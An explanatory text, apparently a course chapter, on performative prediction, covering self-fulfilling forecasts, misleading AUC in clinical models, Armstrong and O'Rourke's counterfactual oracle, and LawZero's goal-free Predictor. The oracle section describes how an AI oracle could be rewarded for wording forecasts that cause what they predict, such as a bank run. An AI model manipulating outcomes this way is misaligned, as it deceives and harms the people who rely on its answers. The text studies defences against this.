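A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicted a traffic jam there. Decision markets are a special case, since their prices influence which option someone chooses.

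Ordinary training assumes that the cases a model will face come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. This is an interventional distribution, where the action is deploying the model. They define the model's performative risk as its average error on D(θ).

### Stable, accurate and beneficial forecasts

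Suppose a school tells students their predicted chance of passing an exam. Without forecasts, 70% of strong students and 30% of weak ones would pass. A forecast above 50% encourages a student and one below 50% discourages them, which raises or lowers their chance of passing by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%.

A model trained on old records predicts that strong students have a 70% chance of passing. After they see this forecast, 74% of them pass. The school retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and 74.8% pass. Further retraining leads to 75%, where the forecast matches the result and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.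 For example, if every driver avoids a road with a predicted jam, the new data show an empty road, the retrained model predicts no jam, and everyone returns.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error:

| Forecast for strong students | Share who pass | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (old records) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.183 |

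The exaggerated forecast has the lowest error because it makes the students' results more uniform, and so easier to predict. For weak students, the forecast with the lowest error is 17%, which lowers their pass rate from 30% to 23%. If the school wanted as many students as possible to pass, it would forecast a 100% chance for everyone. Then 80% of strong students and 40% of weak ones would pass, but the forecasts would be badly wrong.

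Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, asks whether public forecasts can be accurate at all. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they generally can't, because people's reactions may make them wrong. Perdomo proves that a program can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, if it is allowed to randomize. For the road, it could announce a 49% chance of a jam on a randomly chosen half of days and 51% on the rest. If drivers come only when the forecast is below 50%, there will be a jam on just the 49% days, which are half of all days. The forecasts are right on average, although a check that separated the two kinds of day would show that they are wrong on both.

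Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such check and still be as bad as possible. Suppose each student's chance of passing always equals the forecast they are given. If the school tells everyone 50%, half will pass, so the forecast is correct and stable. But its squared error is 0.25, the largest any single forecast could have, and it doesn't help identify who will pass. Telling everyone 100% would have no error, but nor would telling everyone 0%, so the school couldn't use accuracy to choose the forecast that makes everyone pass over the one that makes everyone fail.

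### Prognoses that cause harm and look accurate

An earlier example described doctors who withheld radiotherapy from patients with a poor prognosis, although those patients benefited most. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyze what happens to such a model's measured accuracy. Suppose radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumors, and a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only those whose predicted chance of surviving six months exceeds 50%:

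| Tumor | Patients | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Deploying the model leads to 20 more deaths, but its AUC rises. When a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the better prognosis and the share of deaths given the worse one. Before deployment, these shares were 70/110 and 60/90, for an AUC of 0.65. Afterward they are 70/90 and 80/110, for an AUC of 0.75. Withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model is better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die.

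Conversely, a model that helps patients can score worse once doctors use it. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that watched only the AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw this one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

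Calibration is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumors, and only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, because it either left treatment as it was or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration shows that something changed, but not whether the model caused it. If the hospital responds by retraining, the model will predict 20% and the hospital will keep withholding radiotherapy. The predictions will then be calibrated again, and the harmful policy will persist.

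These proofs cover only a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Randomizing clinicians' access to the model, as discussed earlier, requires neither restriction.

### When a predictor gains by influencing events

Training a model once on old records doesn't reward it for changing the future. It would be rewarded for that if developers published its forecasts and rewarded it when they came true. In the school example, such rewards would favor telling strong students 83%. Researchers worry that a much more capable system could find far more harmful ways to make its answers come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, might word an answer so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future risks usually want the opposite, a warning that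 leads someone to prevent the harm.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a published forecast of 95% would start a run on it and raise the chance to 95%. Under the scoring rule from the last section, 1 − (y − r)², an oracle's expected score is 0.91 if it announces 10% and 0.95 if it announces 95%, so the rule rewards it for causing the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines what happens next:

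- Usually, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

The oracle gets a score of zero whenever people read its answer. It is scored on accuracy only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it, so the answer cannot influence the outcome it is scored on. In the bank example, announcing 10% still has an expected score of 0.91 when an erasure occurs, but announcing 95% has an expected score of only 0.19, because an unread announcement cannot cause a bank run. The best answer is E[F | erasure], where F is the quantity in question. Because erasures happen at random, this equals the interventional prediction E[F | do(nobody reads the answer)].

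The oracle learns only from erasures. If they happen 1% of the time, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions, and people go without answers to about 1,000 of them. More frequent erasures speed up learning but hide more answers. The scoring process must also resist manipulation, and it can score only outcomes that occur. For the oracle to learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

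Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6. Once investors read that, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that investors didn't read, but not for those they did.

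This is a drawback for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn. But it may be an advantage for a warning, because someone deciding whether to act on a danger needs to know what will happen if nobody reads the warning.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A predictor can also go wrong by drawing conclusions from its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model, which predicts each step from the steps before it, learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records don't show what the expert knew, only that whichever box the expert opened contained the prize.

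The model correctly predicts a prize when the expert opens a box. But if the model picks a box itself, the choice is random and has a 50% chance of success. A model that treats its own choice like the expert's will still predict a prize with certainty. The expert's knowledge is a confounder, so P(prize | A=1) is 1 but P(prize | do(A=1)) is 1/2.

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the estimate instead rises to 33%, which makes it more likely to choose that machine again. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each version.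 The version that counted its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while the one that treated them as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three.

They argue that chatbots can make the same mistake. If a chatbot guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the guess becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next, and it may then treat the guess as information about the menu.

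The remedy is to update on the results of an action but not on the fact that the model chose it. To train this, developers can let the model act and then ask an expert what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, while the model's own action stays in the history. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings alone generally can't replace the expert, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. Adding more recordings doesn't remove the confounder. The error from using only recordings is small when the model's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

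### LawZero's predictor without goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by the nonprofit LawZero that combines several of these ideas. Its central component, the Scientist AI Predictor, would estimate the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset would distinguish established facts from claims, so that "someone wrote X" does not count as "X is true". The paper gives requirements and theoretical arguments but does not report a trained system.

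Its main rule is that training must not depend on the consequences of releasing predictions. Developers couldn't reward the Predictor for published forecasts that came true, or choose between versions based on how accurate they were in use. They could add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

The Predictor would still forecast the effects of its own answers, treating each release as an intervention. A released forecast q should satisfy

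q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x. In other words, the forecast should remain correct after people react to it. Applied to the company that would have made 6, the same condition gives 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle would say 6. In the bank example, both 10% and 95% satisfy the condition. A separate program would then choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the program can release one that comes close. It would also withhold any answer whose release the Predictor expects to increase the risk of a specified harm by too much.

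The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use would raise the risk of that harm above a set limit despite the safeguard:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short if we assume that C is finite. The safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

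They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, serious harm requires a chatbot's safeguard to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single flaw that caused all the errors could be far more likely.

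The paper requires the Predictor to answer questions about interventions correctly, but it also doesn't show that the Predictor would learn the effects of actions from ordinary records. It suggests training on examples from sampled causal models and on small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes. It assumes that the data will eventually provide as much information about causes as any observations could. In the example of the two hospitals with identical files but opposite treatment effects, even perfect Bayesian reasoning would give an answer that depends on the prior, unless experiments or further knowledge were available. Bengio and colleagues leave adding intervention queries to the formal model for future work.

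Their guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or agents built around the Predictor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) responds to an earlier version of the proposal and argues that such a system can't reliably filter out every harmful request to a more powerful AI. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favorable but would add independent verification and operational controls.

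Developers could test one part of the design directly by withholding a random share of the forecasts that the safeguard would allow. They could then compare what happens when forecasts are released with what happens when they are withheld, to check whether the Predictor correctly estimated the average effect of release.
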